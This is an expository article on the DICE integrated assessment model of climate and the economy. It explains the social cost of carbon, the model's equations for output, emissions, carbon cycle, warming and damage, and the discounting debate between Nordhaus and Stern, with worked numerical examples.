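# DICE-style climate-economy models and Epstein–Zin preferences

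## What an integrated assessment model does, and the ideas it borrows from economics

DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is a small computer model of the world economy and the climate. Economists use it to weigh the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions against the damage from warming, and to find the carbon price that would balance the two. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, built the first version around 1990. Epstein–Zin preferences, which the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in the late 1980s, describe mathematically how people value uncertain consumption over time. Other researchers later added them to DICE because its usual welfare formula uses one number for both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time, which may be separate attitudes.

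### Emissions as a harm without a price

A power company that burns coal pays for the coal, the workers and the plant, but not for the warming that its carbon dioxide (CO2) causes. People all over the world, many of them not yet born, bear that cost. Economists call a cost of this kind an externality. Because firms and households don't pay for the warming they cause, they emit more than they would if they had to.

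Governments acting alone have little reason to correct this. In his Nobel lecture, *Climate change*, Nordhaus (2018) imagines a country that spends $100 on cutting emissions and so reduces damage worldwide by $200. If only $20 of that benefit falls within its borders, the country loses $80, although the world as a whole gains $100.

The standard remedy goes back to the British economist A. C. Pigou, who argued in the 1920s that whoever causes such a harm should pay a price equal to it. Applying this idea to carbon requires estimating the social cost of carbon (SCC), the present money value of the harm from one more tonne of CO2. In principle, the SCC covers all the effects of warming, good and bad. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), lists farm output, health, flood damage, natural disasters, energy systems, conflict,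 migration and the services of ecosystems. In practice, modellers lack the data for much of this, and whatever they leave out counts as zero, so the EPA thinks its estimates are probably too low.

If policy is already optimal and the economy has no other distortions, the SCC is also the right carbon tax. An emitter who faces that tax will avoid every tonne that costs less to avoid than the harm it would do, and emit the rest.

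### Why the economy and the climate go into one model

Nobody can observe the harm from a single tonne of CO2, so modellers estimate it by comparing two projections of the coming centuries, identical except that one includes a little extra CO2 emitted in one year. They take the difference in consumption in every later year, convert those differences to their value today and add them up.

How much an extra tonne of CO2 warms the planet depends on how much CO2 the air already holds. The harm from that warming depends on how warm the world already is and on how large an economy there is to damage. Both depend on past economic growth, which drives emissions, and damage in turn slows growth. An integrated assessment model is a set of equations that represents the economy and the climate system together so that these links stay consistent. The Nobel Prize's *Integrating nature and knowledge into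 economics* (2018), a plain-language account of the award Nordhaus won, divides his models into three modules. One tracks carbon as it moves between the air, the upper ocean and living things, and the deep ocean. Another calculates the path of global temperature from the concentration of CO2. The third is a model of economic growth that calculates output, emissions and damages.

The links affect the SCC estimate. In *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) present the 2023 version of the model, DICE-2023. They estimate the SCC for 2020 at $66 per tonne of CO2 (in 2019 dollars) under current policies and $50 under the best policy the model can find. The second estimate is lower because deep emissions cuts keep the world cooler, and another tonne does less damage in a cooler world.

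### Where DICE came from

Nordhaus started in the mid-1970s with a simple model of energy and climate. He discarded it, tried a small macroeconomic model with Gary Yohe in 1983 and a static model with a damage function in 1990, and settled on DICE in publications of 1992 and 1994. Through all these changes he kept one discovery from his earliest work, that software searching for the economy's best path also calculates the welfare lost from one more unit of emissions. Nordhaus remembered puzzling over these figures on his first printout in 1975. By 1977 he had recognised them as carbon taxes, and the name "social cost of carbon" came much later.

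DICE was not the first integrated assessment model. In *Remembering William Nordhaus, with Robert Stavins*, a November 2026 interview from Resources for the Future, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins compares Nordhaus to Henry Ford, who did not build the first American car either. Stavins partly credits the model's influence to Nordhaus's decision to publish the code from the beginning, which was very unusual at the time. Anyone could change part of DICE, including its description of society's preferences, and run it again. The Obama and Biden administrations both used the model in making policy.

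Nordhaus won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics "for integrating climate change into long-run macroeconomic analysis". He shared it with Paul Romer, who studied how new ideas drive growth. DICE-2023, which Nordhaus wrote with Lint Barrage, was the last full version published before he died on 30 October 2026.

### Finding the best policy and judging a given one

Modellers can use these models to evaluate a policy by entering a path of carbon prices or emission cuts and calculating the resulting warming, damage and consumption. They can also use them to optimise, which means specifying what counts as a good outcome and having the computer search for the path that scores highest. DICE is mainly an optimising model, but it can do both.

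Barrage and Nordhaus use their model both to evaluate a given policy and to calculate an optimal one. For the first, they enter the pledges that countries made under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, extended beyond 2030 on an assumed trend. The emissions control rate, meaning the share of emissions that policy removes, then reaches 27 per cent in 2050, and the present value of the world's consumption is about $85 trillion higher than under current policies. On the optimal path, the control rate reaches 39 per cent in 2050 and 84 per cent in 2100, and the gain is about $120 trillion. Warming in 2100 is 2.6 °C on that path, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies. These figures assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, which they call highly optimistic.

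The EPA estimates are of the evaluating kind. The agency takes outside projections of population, income and emissions, runs them through a climate model and three alternative estimates of damage, and discounts the result. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, had recommended a similar sequence of steps, repeated for many possible futures to give a present value for each.

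When a model evaluates fixed projections, society's attitudes to risk and time affect only the value placed on the projected harm. In an optimising model, they also affect how much the simulated world saves, how fast it grows and how much it emits, so changing preferences can affect the SCC in several ways.

### Utility and the dislike of risk

To search for the best path, the computer needs a score for every path. Economists build that score from a utility curve, which converts consumption into wellbeing. The curve rises because more consumption is better, and it flattens because an extra dollar does less for someone who already has plenty. For example, the curve 10 − 300/c, where c is consumption, gives 4 points to a consumption of 50, 6 to 75, 7 to 100 and 8 to 150. Going from 50 to 100 adds three points, but going from 100 to 150 adds only one.

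A gamble that pays 50 or 150 with equal odds has an average payoff of 100. Expected utility is the rule of valuing a gamble by its average points instead of its average payoff. The two payoffs here give 4 and 8 points, which average 6, the same as a sure 75 would give. So a person with this curve would find the gamble and a guaranteed 75 equally good. The 75 is the gamble's certainty equivalent. It is 25 less than the average payoff, and the person would give up that difference to avoid the risk.

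How far the certainty equivalent falls below the average depends on how sharply the curve bends. Economists usually work with a family of curves in which a single number, relative risk aversion (γ), fixes the bend. For the gamble above, and any γ other than 1, the certainty equivalent is

(½ × 50^(1−γ) + ½ × 150^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)).

The curve with the points has γ = 2. Other values give quite different answers:

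| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Certainty equivalent of 50 or 150 | Given up to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 80.4 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 |
| 10 | 54.0 | 46.0 |

"Relative" means that only proportions count, so with γ = 2, a gamble on 500 or 1,500 is worth a sure 750. A γ of 10 looks extreme in the table, since the person would trade the gamble for a sure amount only slightly above its worst outcome. On small risks it looks mild. For a gamble on 99 or 101, someone with γ = 10 would give up only about 0.05 to avoid the risk. Researchers disagree about which of these cases should guide the choice of γ for climate policy, where the stakes are large and nobody has lived through the outcomes.

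### Time, and why one number does two jobs

Climate policy costs money now and pays off over a century or more, so a model needs a discount rate to compare dollars at different dates. At 1 per cent a year, $1,000 of damage a hundred years from now counts as about $370 today; at 5 per cent it counts as less than $8. With constant discount rates in DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus get a social cost of carbon (SCC) for 2020 of $485 at 1 per cent and $32 at 5 per cent.

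Nordhaus warns that people often confuse this discount rate, which applies to goods, with the discount rate on wellbeing. The rate on wellbeing, called the pure rate of time preference (ρ), gives future people's wellbeing less weight only because they live later. At ρ = 1.5 per cent a year, wellbeing a century from now gets a bit under a quarter of the weight of the same wellbeing today, compared with about nine tenths at 0.1 per cent.

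Growth also contributes to the goods discount rate. If people in the next century are richer, an extra dollar is worth less to them, and the elasticity of marginal utility (φ) measures how much less. To someone with twice the consumption, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much if φ = 2 and about a thousandth as much if φ = 10.

Economists often describe the same attitude with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (ψ), which measures how readily people move consumption between dates. If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, a household with ψ = 0.5 adjusts its saving so that its consumption grows half a percentage point faster each year, while for a household with ψ = 1.5 the increase is one and a half points. A low ψ means a strong preference for even consumption over time. In standard DICE, ψ equals 1/φ.

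Using the same curve for both time and risk causes a problem. Suppose consumption is certain to be 50 for this generation and 150 for the next, and both count equally. A planner who uses the curve above adds up the points as in the gamble, with dates in place of chances, and finds this path as good as 75 for both generations. A planner who sets the number to 10 to be very cautious about risk must also judge 50 followed by 150 to be barely better than 54 followed by 54. Few people who dislike gambling would put so little value on their grandchildren being better off than they are.

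Barrage and Nordhaus state that φ in DICE concerns consumption across generations, and that they do not use it to represent risk aversion. While the model follows one known future, that is its only role. But if a researcher makes something uncertain, such as climate sensitivity (the long-run warming from a doubling of CO2 in the air), and averages utility over the possible outcomes, φ also sets the dislike of risk, so γ = φ = 1/ψ necessarily. Raising φ to express more worry about a climate disaster can then perversely lower the carbon price, because it also makes damage to richer descendants count for less.

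Epstein–Zin preferences remove the tie between γ and ψ by adding up welfare over time differently. A planner can then set both γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5. The gamble on 50 or 150 is still worth only 54.0, while the certain path from 50 to 150 is worth about 91 at each date. Researchers put these preferences into DICE to find out whether climate policy changes when dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time are measured separately, and if so, in which direction and by how much.

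## The DICE model, equation by equation

DICE runs in five-year steps, starting in 2020. At each step, an imaginary planner acting for the whole world chooses how much output to invest and what share of emissions to cut. The equations describe how a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020 adds to the CO2 in the atmosphere, raises the temperature and damages the economy.

Papers about DICE use γ for capital's share of output and ψ for the damage coefficients. Here γ and ψ already stand for relative risk aversion and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, so the equations below show the capital share and damage coefficients as numbers.

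### Output, consumption and investment

World output, after damage from warming and spending on emission cuts, is

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y, where Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7.

Y is gross output, or what the world would produce if warming did no harm and nobody paid to cut emissions. K is the stock of machines, buildings and other capital, L is population, and A is productivity. The exponents mean that 1 per cent more capital raises output by about 0.3 per cent. Ω is the share of output lost to damage, and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions.

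Population and productivity follow paths set outside the model. In their April 2023 draft, Barrage and Nordhaus assume that population levels off at 10.8 billion, in line with UN projections. Productivity grows by about 1.7 per cent a year at first and more slowly later.

The planner divides output between consumption and investment. Investment adds to the capital stock, which also wears out. Arandjelović, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Solving stochastic climate-economy models*, write out the 2016 version in full, with capital wearing out at 10 per cent a year. About 59 per cent of it therefore survives a five-year step:

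capital next period = 0.59 × capital now + 5 × yearly investment.

Under this equation, a world that loses output to a heatwave invests less that year and so produces a little less in later years. The planner maximises the discounted sum of the utility of consumption per person, weighted by population.

### Emissions

Yearly CO2 emissions are

E = (σ × Y + land emissions) × (1 − μ),

where σ is the CO2 that industry emits per dollar of output without any policy, and μ is the emissions control rate. In the draft, σ starts at 0.291 tonnes per $1,000 and falls by 1.5 per cent a year at first, as economies use less energy and cleaner fuels. Clearing forests and other changes in land use add 5.9 billion tonnes in 2020, and this amount shrinks by about 2 per cent a year.

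Gross output of about $135 trillion in 2020 thus produces 39 billion tonnes from industry and 45 billion in total. Current policies cut emissions by about 5 per cent, to 43 billion. The decline in σ is too slow to offset economic growth, and baseline emissions reach 76 billion tonnes a year by 2100, according to DICEModel.jl's *DICE2023 (single region) Results*, which compares a rewritten version of the model with the official tables.

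Through DICE-2016, the control rate applied only to industrial CO2. In DICE-2023 it also covers land emissions, methane and most other greenhouse gases. With these included, abatable emissions in 2020 are 40 per cent larger than industrial CO2 emissions alone. This makes ambitious temperature targets achievable, although Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge in the draft that some sources, such as methane from cattle, may be harder to cut than their single control rate implies.

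### How long the tonne stays in the air

Plants, soils and oceans absorb part of each tonne within a few years and another part over centuries, and some of it stays in the air for longer than any policy horizon. DICE-2023 represents this with DFAIR, an adaptation of a small climate model called FaIR (Finite Amplitude Impulse Response). The equations split each tonne among four reservoirs, each of which empties at its own speed. The reservoirs are a bookkeeping device and correspond to no real places. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, who add an AI industry to DICE-2023, list the values:

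| Reservoir | Share of each tonne | Decay time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.73% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 22.40% | 394.4 |
| 3 | 28.24% | 36.53 |
| 4 | 27.63% | 4.304 |

(They print the last share as 28.24 per cent, apparently by mistake, since the four add up to 100 only with 27.63.) The rule for every reservoir is

yearly change = share × emissions − content / (α × decay time).

The number α makes the sinks weaken. Oceans and forests that have already taken up a lot of carbon absorb the next tonne more slowly, and warming slows them further. To set α, the model first calculates how many of the next 100 years an average tonne would spend in the air:

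years in the air = 32.4 + 0.019 × carbon absorbed so far + 4.165 × warming,

with carbon in billions of tonnes and warming in °C. It then searches for the α at which the four reservoirs reproduce that number. Working this through for three different worlds, and holding α constant afterwards, gives:

| World | Carbon absorbed (billion tonnes) | Warming | Years in the air, out of 100 | α | Share left after a century |
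|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1765 | 0 | 0 °C | 32 | 0.12 | 24% |
| Roughly 2020 | 350 | 1.25 °C | 44 | 0.46 | 35% |
| Hot future | 1,000 | 3.6 °C | 66 | 3.3 | 55% |

Earlier versions of DICE had no such effect. As evidence that it matters, Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of detailed carbon-cycle models. A century after a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon, 30 per cent of it was still in the air, compared with 70 per cent for a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. DFAIR closely matches past concentrations and the detailed models' results for small pulses, but it poorly matches the detailed models' results for the largest pulse, which is close to all the carbon in the world's fossil fuels.

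### From carbon to warming

CO2 in the air traps heat. Climate scientists measure the effect as radiative forcing, in watts per square metre:

F = 3.93 × log2(M / 588) + forcing from other gases and sources.

M is the carbon in the air in billions of tonnes, and 588 is its level in 1765. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of CO2 adds the same 3.93 watts per square metre, so an extra tonne traps less heat when the air already holds more CO2. On the baseline path, the concentration rises from 416 parts per million in 2020 to 775 in 2100, and the heat that one more tonne traps falls by almost half. But the carbon sinks also weaken, so the tonne stays in the air longer, and the two effects largely cancel.

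The temperature responds in two parts, one fast and one slow. Each moves towards its own long-run level at its own speed:

fast part next period = fast part now × e^(−5/4.07) + 0.44 × F × (1 − e^(−5/4.07))

slow part next period = slow part now × e^(−5/236) + 0.324 × F × (1 − e^(−5/236)).

The fast part represents the surface and upper ocean, with a lag of about four years, and the slow part represents the deep ocean, with a lag of 236 years. Total warming is their sum. If CO2 suddenly doubled and stayed there, modelled warming would be about 1.25 °C after five years, 1.8 °C after twenty and 2.2 °C after a hundred. In the long run it would reach 3.93 × (0.44 + 0.324) = 3.0 °C. This is the model's climate sensitivity, and Barrage and Nordhaus chose the parameters to match the centre of the range given by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

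Together, the carbon and temperature equations imply that a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020 makes the world roughly 0.3 trillionths of a degree warmer for most of the century.

### Damage

The share of output lost to warming is

Ω = 0.003467 × T²,

where T is the rise in average temperature since 1765. At 3 °C the loss is 0.003467 × 3² = 0.0312, or 3.12 per cent of world output. At 4.5 °C it is 7.0 per cent.

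The 3.12 per cent is the sum of three parts. A synthesis of published studies accounts for 1.62 points. Another point comes from a study of tipping points by Simon Dietz and colleagues, and DICE treats it as a smooth addition to damage rather than as an uncertain event. Barrage and Nordhaus add the last half point on their own judgement, for impacts that nobody has measured well. The DICE-2016 coefficient, which Arandjelović and colleagues give as 0.00236, implies a loss of 2.1 per cent at 3 °C. The new coefficient is about one and a half times as large, although Barrage and Nordhaus describe it as almost twice as large.

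Because the formula squares the temperature, each degree does more harm than the one before. At 1 °C, a further small rise reduces output at a rate of 0.7 per cent per degree, and at 3 °C the rate is 2.1 per cent. Suppose the world reaches 3 °C around 2080 with an output of $600 trillion. The 0.3 trillionths of a degree of warming from the tonne emitted in 2020 would then reduce that year's output by a little under $4. Discounted at 4 per cent a year for 60 years, that loss has a present value of about 36 cents. The SCC is the sum of these discounted amounts over every year from the emission onwards.

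The damage formula rests on strong assumptions. The share of output lost depends only on the current global average temperature, so it is the same after a fast rise to 2 °C as after a slow one, and the same in the hundredth year at 2 °C as in the first. A world twice as rich therefore loses twice as many dollars at the same temperature.

### The cost of cutting emissions, and the backstop

The share of output that goes on cutting emissions is

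Λ = θ × μ^2.6.

θ is the share needed to cut emissions to zero, 10.9 per cent of output in 2020 and 2.7 per cent in 2100. It depends on the price of a backstop technology, which stands for whatever could replace all fossil fuels if people paid enough for it, perhaps solar power, nuclear power or something not yet invented. From a set of detailed energy models, Barrage and Nordhaus take a median backstop price of $515 per tonne of CO2 in 2050. They assume that it falls by 1 per cent a year until then, so it is about $695 in 2020, and by 0.1 per cent a year afterwards.

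The link between the backstop price and θ takes a little algebra. Let s be the emissions per dollar of output that policy can cut. Leaving aside the few per cent of output that warming destroys, cutting a share μ removes μ × s × Y tonnes and costs θ × μ^2.6 × Y dollars. One more tonne therefore costs 2.6 × θ × μ^1.6 / s. When μ reaches 1 and fossil fuels are gone, this must equal the backstop price, so θ = backstop price × s / 2.6. For 2020, that is $695 × 0.000407 / 2.6, or about 0.109, the 10.9 per cent above. It also follows that

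cost of the last tonne cut = backstop price × μ^1.6.

If the carbon price is $100 and the backstop price is $515, firms cut emissions until the last tonne costs them $100, so μ = (100/515)^(1/1.6), or about 0.36. The same formula reproduces the published control rates for 2050: 27 per cent at $63 under the extended Paris pledges, 39 per cent at $115 on the optimal path, and 55 per cent at $200 on a path that keeps warming below 2 °C.

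Because the exponent is 2.6, cutting 36 per cent of emissions costs only 7 per cent as much as cutting all of them. This partly explains why the optimal path in DICE includes some cuts immediately under almost any assumptions, but complete decarbonisation only much later.

Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the backstop price is controversial and is high compared with some estimates for renewable energy and carbon capture. They also let it fall on a fixed schedule. A high carbon price would encourage invention, as they concede in their draft, but nobody has a well-tested equation for how much.

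### Why the optimum equates two costs

Suppose an extra tonne does $125 of harm and the most expensive tonne that firms now avoid costs them $90. Avoiding one more tonne would leave the world about $35 better off. The planner keeps cutting emissions until the cost of avoiding the last tonne has risen to the SCC, because any further cut would cost more than the harm it prevented. The SCC falls slightly as emissions are cut, so the model has to solve for the control rate and the SCC together.

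To express the SCC in dollars, the model divides the welfare lost from one more tonne by the welfare gained from one more dollar of consumption. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, notes that the carbon tax equals the SCC only while the control rate is unconstrained. In DICE-2023 the rate can rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years, and it cannot exceed 100 per cent before 2120. The 12-point limit holds the optimal rate to 24 per cent in 2030, so the cost of cutting the last tonne stays below the SCC until then.

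Even in 2050, when no limit applies on the optimal path, the published SCC is $125 and the carbon price is $115. They probably differ because raising the control rate cuts methane and other gases along with CO2, whereas the SCC measures the harm from CO2 alone.

### Solving the model

Standard DICE has no randomness. The planner knows in 2020 what productivity will be in 2200 and exactly how the climate will respond, so can fix every choice at the start. A computer can then treat the whole future as one optimisation problem. GAMS's *nordhausdice.py*, a copy of the DICE-2016 code, covers 100 periods of five years with two choices in each, so the problem has 200 unknowns.

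The software, also called GAMS, starts from a guess, replaces the curved equations with straight-line approximations near that guess, finds a better set of numbers and repeats. The method can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, though Barrage and Nordhaus report that they have seen no sign of this in years of use. Solving eleven scenarios takes 12 seconds on a good personal computer.

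If productivity or the climate can change unpredictably, the best choice in 2050 depends on what has happened by then, so planners can't sensibly follow a single list of numbers set in advance. Arandjelović and colleagues explain that researchers then need a rule that gives the best choice for every combination of state variables, such as capital, carbon and temperature. DICE-2016 has six state variables. DICE-2023 has eight: capital, four carbon reservoirs, two parts of the temperature and a running total of emissions. Each additional state variable multiplies the number of combinations a computer has to cover, so modellers who add risk to DICE often simplify its climate.

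### Results by version

The SCC in DICE has risen with each recent version. When Barrage and Nordhaus reran the baseline of the 1992 model for their draft, they got $18 per tonne of CO2 in 2019 dollars. For DICE-2016, Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023), in *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*, quote $31 in 2015 dollars, without stating whether it belongs to the baseline or the optimal path. DICE-2023 gives different values on different paths, all in 2019 dollars:

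| Path in DICE-2023 | SCC in 2020 | SCC in 2050 | Warming in 2100 | Output lost to damage in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (current policies) | $66 | $175 | 3.6 °C | 4.4% |
| Paris pledges, extended | $61 | $159 | 3.0 °C | 3.1% |
| Optimal | $50 | $125 | 2.6 °C | 2.3% |
| Best path below 2 °C | $75 | $213 | 2.0 °C | 1.4% |

The path that stays below 2 °C has the least damage but the highest SCC, because under a strict limit the world must offset each extra tonne with an expensive cut elsewhere. The SCC includes the cost of that cut.

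Projected warming has fallen between versions, while the SCC has risen. The DICE-2016 baseline reached 4.5 °C in 2100, nearly a degree more than the current one, and Barrage and Nordhaus list a significantly cooler optimal path among the main changes since then. Several revisions contributed to these results, including higher damage, a lower discount rate, a wider set of gases to cut and a new climate module. In their draft, Barrage and Nordhaus left separating these contributions for later, so the rise in the SCC from 2016 to 2023 should not be taken as a measure of how much estimated climate damage has increased.

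### Is the damage too low?

Critics have attacked the damage function more than any other equation in DICE, usually because they think its damages are too low. The studies behind the 1.62 per cent generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme weather and social unrest. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner reviewed the evidence and estimated much higher damages. Barrage and Nordhaus take 9 per cent of output at 3 °C as a reasonable middle of Howard and Sterner's preferred estimates, nearly three times the loss in DICE.

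Barrage and Nordhaus then ran the model with that figure. The SCC in 2020 on the optimal path rises from $50 to $124, the control rate in 2050 rises from 39 to 65 per cent, and warming in 2100 falls to 1.9 °C. With these damages, ordinary cost–benefit analysis supports the 2 °C target. Barrage and Nordhaus have reservations about how Howard and Sterner chose and handled their studies, but call the result a reasonable and more pessimistic reading of the evidence. Their own allowance for missing impacts is half a percentage point of output, and no data show that this is more accurate than an allowance of five points.

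Other reviews estimate smaller losses than DICE. Ye and colleagues use a synthesis of 69 estimates by Richard Tol, a co-author of their paper, which implies a loss of about 2.1 per cent at 3 °C, compared with 3.12 per cent in DICE. They attribute the difference mainly to which studies each review included and how it weighted them. They also test a damage function based on studies that link temperature to the growth of output rather than its level. At 3 °C, this function lowers the world's yearly growth by about 0.6 percentage points. The effect accumulates, so after fifty years at 3 °C, output would be about a quarter lower than without the warming. Whether warming harms growth or only the level of output therefore matters more than whether the loss at 3 °C is 2 or 3 per cent.

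Another objection is that DICE has a single good, so losing a forest counts the same as losing factory output of equal value, and more factory output can always make up for the forest. Drupp and Hänsel, in *Relative Prices and Climate Policy*, model natural amenities as becoming scarcer, and so more valuable, as the economy grows. In their central case, this has the same effect as cutting the pure rate of time preference by 0.6 percentage points, which raises the SCC.

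The last dispute is about extreme warming. Barrage and Nordhaus fitted the damage function to estimates for warming of up to 4 °C and warn that it does not suit higher temperatures. Extrapolated, it gives a loss of 12.5 per cent of output at 6 °C and 50 per cent at 12 °C. The economist Martin Weitzman thought this implausible and proposed an extra term that raises the loss at 6 °C to 50 per cent. Cai notes that this change makes the SCC significantly higher.

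The draft defends the formula on the grounds that temperatures stay between 1 and 4 °C for the first hundred years in all the scenarios. The baseline does not quite fit, because it warms from 3.6 °C in 2100 to 4.9 °C in 2150 and passes 4 °C a few years before 2120. The baseline SCC of $66 includes the discounted damage from the hotter years that follow. The warning matters less for the optimal path, where the temperature is already falling by 2150. It matters more once researchers make climate sensitivity uncertain, because some possible futures are then much hotter than the average.

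### Was the climate module wrong?

The criticism of the climate equations is easier to settle because economists can compare the equations with detailed climate models. *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) describes the usual benchmark for the carbon cycle. Scientists add 100 billion tonnes of carbon to the air in several carbon-cycle models that start in balance, and record how quickly it leaves. Economists then fit a small model to the average result.

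Up to 2016, DICE moved carbon between three boxes (the air, the upper ocean and the deep ocean) at constant rates. With the parameters that Arandjelović and colleagues list for DICE-2016, nearly 60 per cent of any pulse is still in the air after a century, about twice the 30 per cent in the benchmark. The old temperature equations also warm the surface too slowly. After a sudden doubling of CO2, they produce 0.4 °C of warming in the first five years and 1.2 °C in twenty, compared with 1.25 °C and 1.8 °C in DICE-2023. The two errors partly offset each other in the SCC, because the excess carbon increases damage while the slow warming delays it to years that are discounted more heavily.

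Cai reports that Doris Folini and colleagues reached the same conclusion more formally. They fitted the climate equations of DICE-2016 to the output of comprehensive climate models and found the original parameters badly calibrated. DICE-2023 replaced both the carbon-cycle and temperature equations, so this criticism applies to the older versions, but it still matters because much of the literature on risk builds on them. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares baseline emissions under nine calibrations of the climate module. Climate sensitivity explains most of the variation in emissions. The carbon cycle explains much less because the benchmark tests constrain it tightly.

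Smith and colleagues went further. Their model, FaIR-DICE, replaces the climate module in DICE-2016 with a fuller version of FaIR, updates the population and output figures, and uses three-year time steps. They generated 1.5 million sets of climate parameters, kept 1,001 that fit both observed warming and the IPCC's ranges, and calculated the optimal path for each.

With the discounting of DICE-2016, the median SCC for 2023 is $26 in 2020 dollars, and 90 per cent of the runs fall between $15 and $44. Median warming in 2100 is 2.9 °C. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference from the older $31 partly to their updated economic assumptions, particularly a smaller future population, though their slower consumption growth also lowers the discount rate, which on its own would raise the SCC. They found that a trial version of DICE-2023 gave temperatures well within their range but CO2 concentrations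 that were somewhat too high, probably because its carbon parameters are slightly out of date.

Many studies that add uncertainty to DICE vary only climate sensitivity and leave the rest of the climate module unchanged. When Smith and colleagues did this with a sensitivity of 5 °C, the model warmed far more over the past century than the real world has. A sensitivity that high can fit the record only if other parts of the climate module change too, for example if air pollution has masked more of the warming by reflecting sunlight. Studies that ignore this may include futures that past temperatures already rule out. FaIR-DICE covers 1,001 possible climates, but the planner in each run knows from the start which one is real, so the spread from $15 to $44 does not account for risk aversion.

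## Discounting and risk in the standard DICE model

The planner in DICE scores each possible future with one number, and the equations for output, emissions and damage only determine which futures are possible. The score is

W = sum over all years t of L(t) × [c(t)^(1−φ) / (1−φ)] × (1 + ρ)^(−t),

where L is population, c is consumption per person and t counts years from 2020. The square bracket is the utility curve, whose bend depends on φ, the elasticity of marginal utility. The last factor shrinks the wellbeing of later generations at the pure rate of time preference, ρ.

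### The Ramsey rule

This formula implies a discount rate for money. Suppose the planner takes one dollar from consumption today and delivers X dollars in year t. The slope of the utility curve is c^(−φ), so the dollar given up today costs c(0)^(−φ) in wellbeing. Each dollar delivered later adds c(t)^(−φ) × (1 + ρ)^(−t). Population drops out, because a dollar shared among more people adds less to each of them but reaches more of them. The planner breaks even when

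X = (1 + ρ)^t × (c(t) / c(0))^φ.

If consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, the ratio c(t)/c(0) is (1 + g)^t. For small rates, X then grows by about ρ + φg a year, which gives the rule that economists name after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + φg.

DICE-2016 has ρ = 1.5 per cent and φ = 1.45. With growth of 2 per cent a year, r is 1.5 + 1.45 × 2 = 4.4 per cent, and $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $13 today. Growth accounts for two thirds of that rate and ρ for the rest. *Implied CO2-Price and Interest Rate of Carbon* (2023) similarly reports that DICE-2016 requires a return of about 4 per cent on emission cuts in the first ten years, and that most of the excess over 1.5 per cent comes from the curvature of the utility function.

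The result therefore depends heavily on how rich the modeller expects people to become. The same $1,000 counts as about $53 with growth of 1 per cent, and as about $226 with no growth, when ρ is the only source of discounting.

### Nordhaus and the market

Nobody can observe ρ or φ directly, but a modeller can compare r with the returns on real investments, because the planner in DICE invests in machines and buildings until the return on the last one equals r. *Impact of COVID-19 type events on the economy and climate* (2021) calls this the descriptive approach. Nordhaus chose ρ and φ so that consumption growth and the return on capital in the model match observations.

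One observed return cannot determine both ρ and φ. With 2 per cent growth, a return of 4.4 per cent fits ρ = 1.5 and φ = 1.45, but it also fits ρ = 0.4 and φ = 2, or ρ = 2.4 and φ = 1. These pairs imply different discount rates only when growth is not 2 per cent. If growth slows to 1 per cent, the rates are about 3, 2.4 and 3.4 per cent respectively, so the long-run SCC also differs.

In their April 2023 draft, Barrage and Nordhaus lowered ρ to 1 per cent and raised φ to 1.5 because market interest rates had fallen. Their discount rate falls from 4.5 per cent in 2020 to 3.4 per cent in 2100, as growth slows from about 2.3 to 1.6 per cent a year. It averages 3.9 per cent over the century, compared with 4.2 per cent in DICE-2016. These rates are high by the standards of climate policy. Hogan and Wagner (2020), in *Carbon Prices, Preferences, and the Timing of Uncertainty*, put Nordhaus's preferred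 rate over the years at around 4.25 per cent, against a central rate of 3 per cent in the Obama administration's estimates. They attribute much of the gap between Nordhaus's SCC estimate and the administration's to this difference.

### Stern and the ethical case

The British economist Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the UK government in 2006, rejected the market as a guide to discounting. He argued that the only good reason to give future wellbeing less weight is that a catastrophe might wipe out humanity first. He set ρ at 0.1 per cent a year to cover that chance, and φ at 1. With the review's growth rate of 1.3 per cent, r is 1.4 per cent. At 2 per cent growth, r would be 2.1 per cent, and $1,000 of damage a century from now would count as about $125 today, nearly ten times as much as in DICE-2016.

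*Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024) traces the argument over discounting to a 1992 exchange between Nordhaus and William Cline, and credits Kenneth Arrow and colleagues with naming the two positions "descriptive" and "prescriptive" in 1996. Stern's review showed how much the disagreement matters for policy. As *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts, Nordhaus discounted the future fairly heavily and favoured modest, gradual emissions cuts, whereas Stern called for immediate, deep ones.

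Nordhaus replied in 2007 with a thought experiment in which a flaw in the climate reduces consumption by 0.1 per cent every year from 2200 onwards, for ever. With Stern's parameters, the present generation should give up as much as 56 per cent of one year's consumption to remove the flaw. When φ = 1, losing 0.1 per cent of consumption reduces wellbeing by the same amount however rich people are. Discounted at ρ = 0.1 per cent, these losses add up to about 0.82 units of utility, the same loss as from cutting one year's consumption by 56 per cent. At ρ = 1.5 per cent, the justified sacrifice is under half a per cent of a year's consumption. Stern's supporters can answer that a loss borne by every generation for ever is large, and that only a preference for the present makes it look small.

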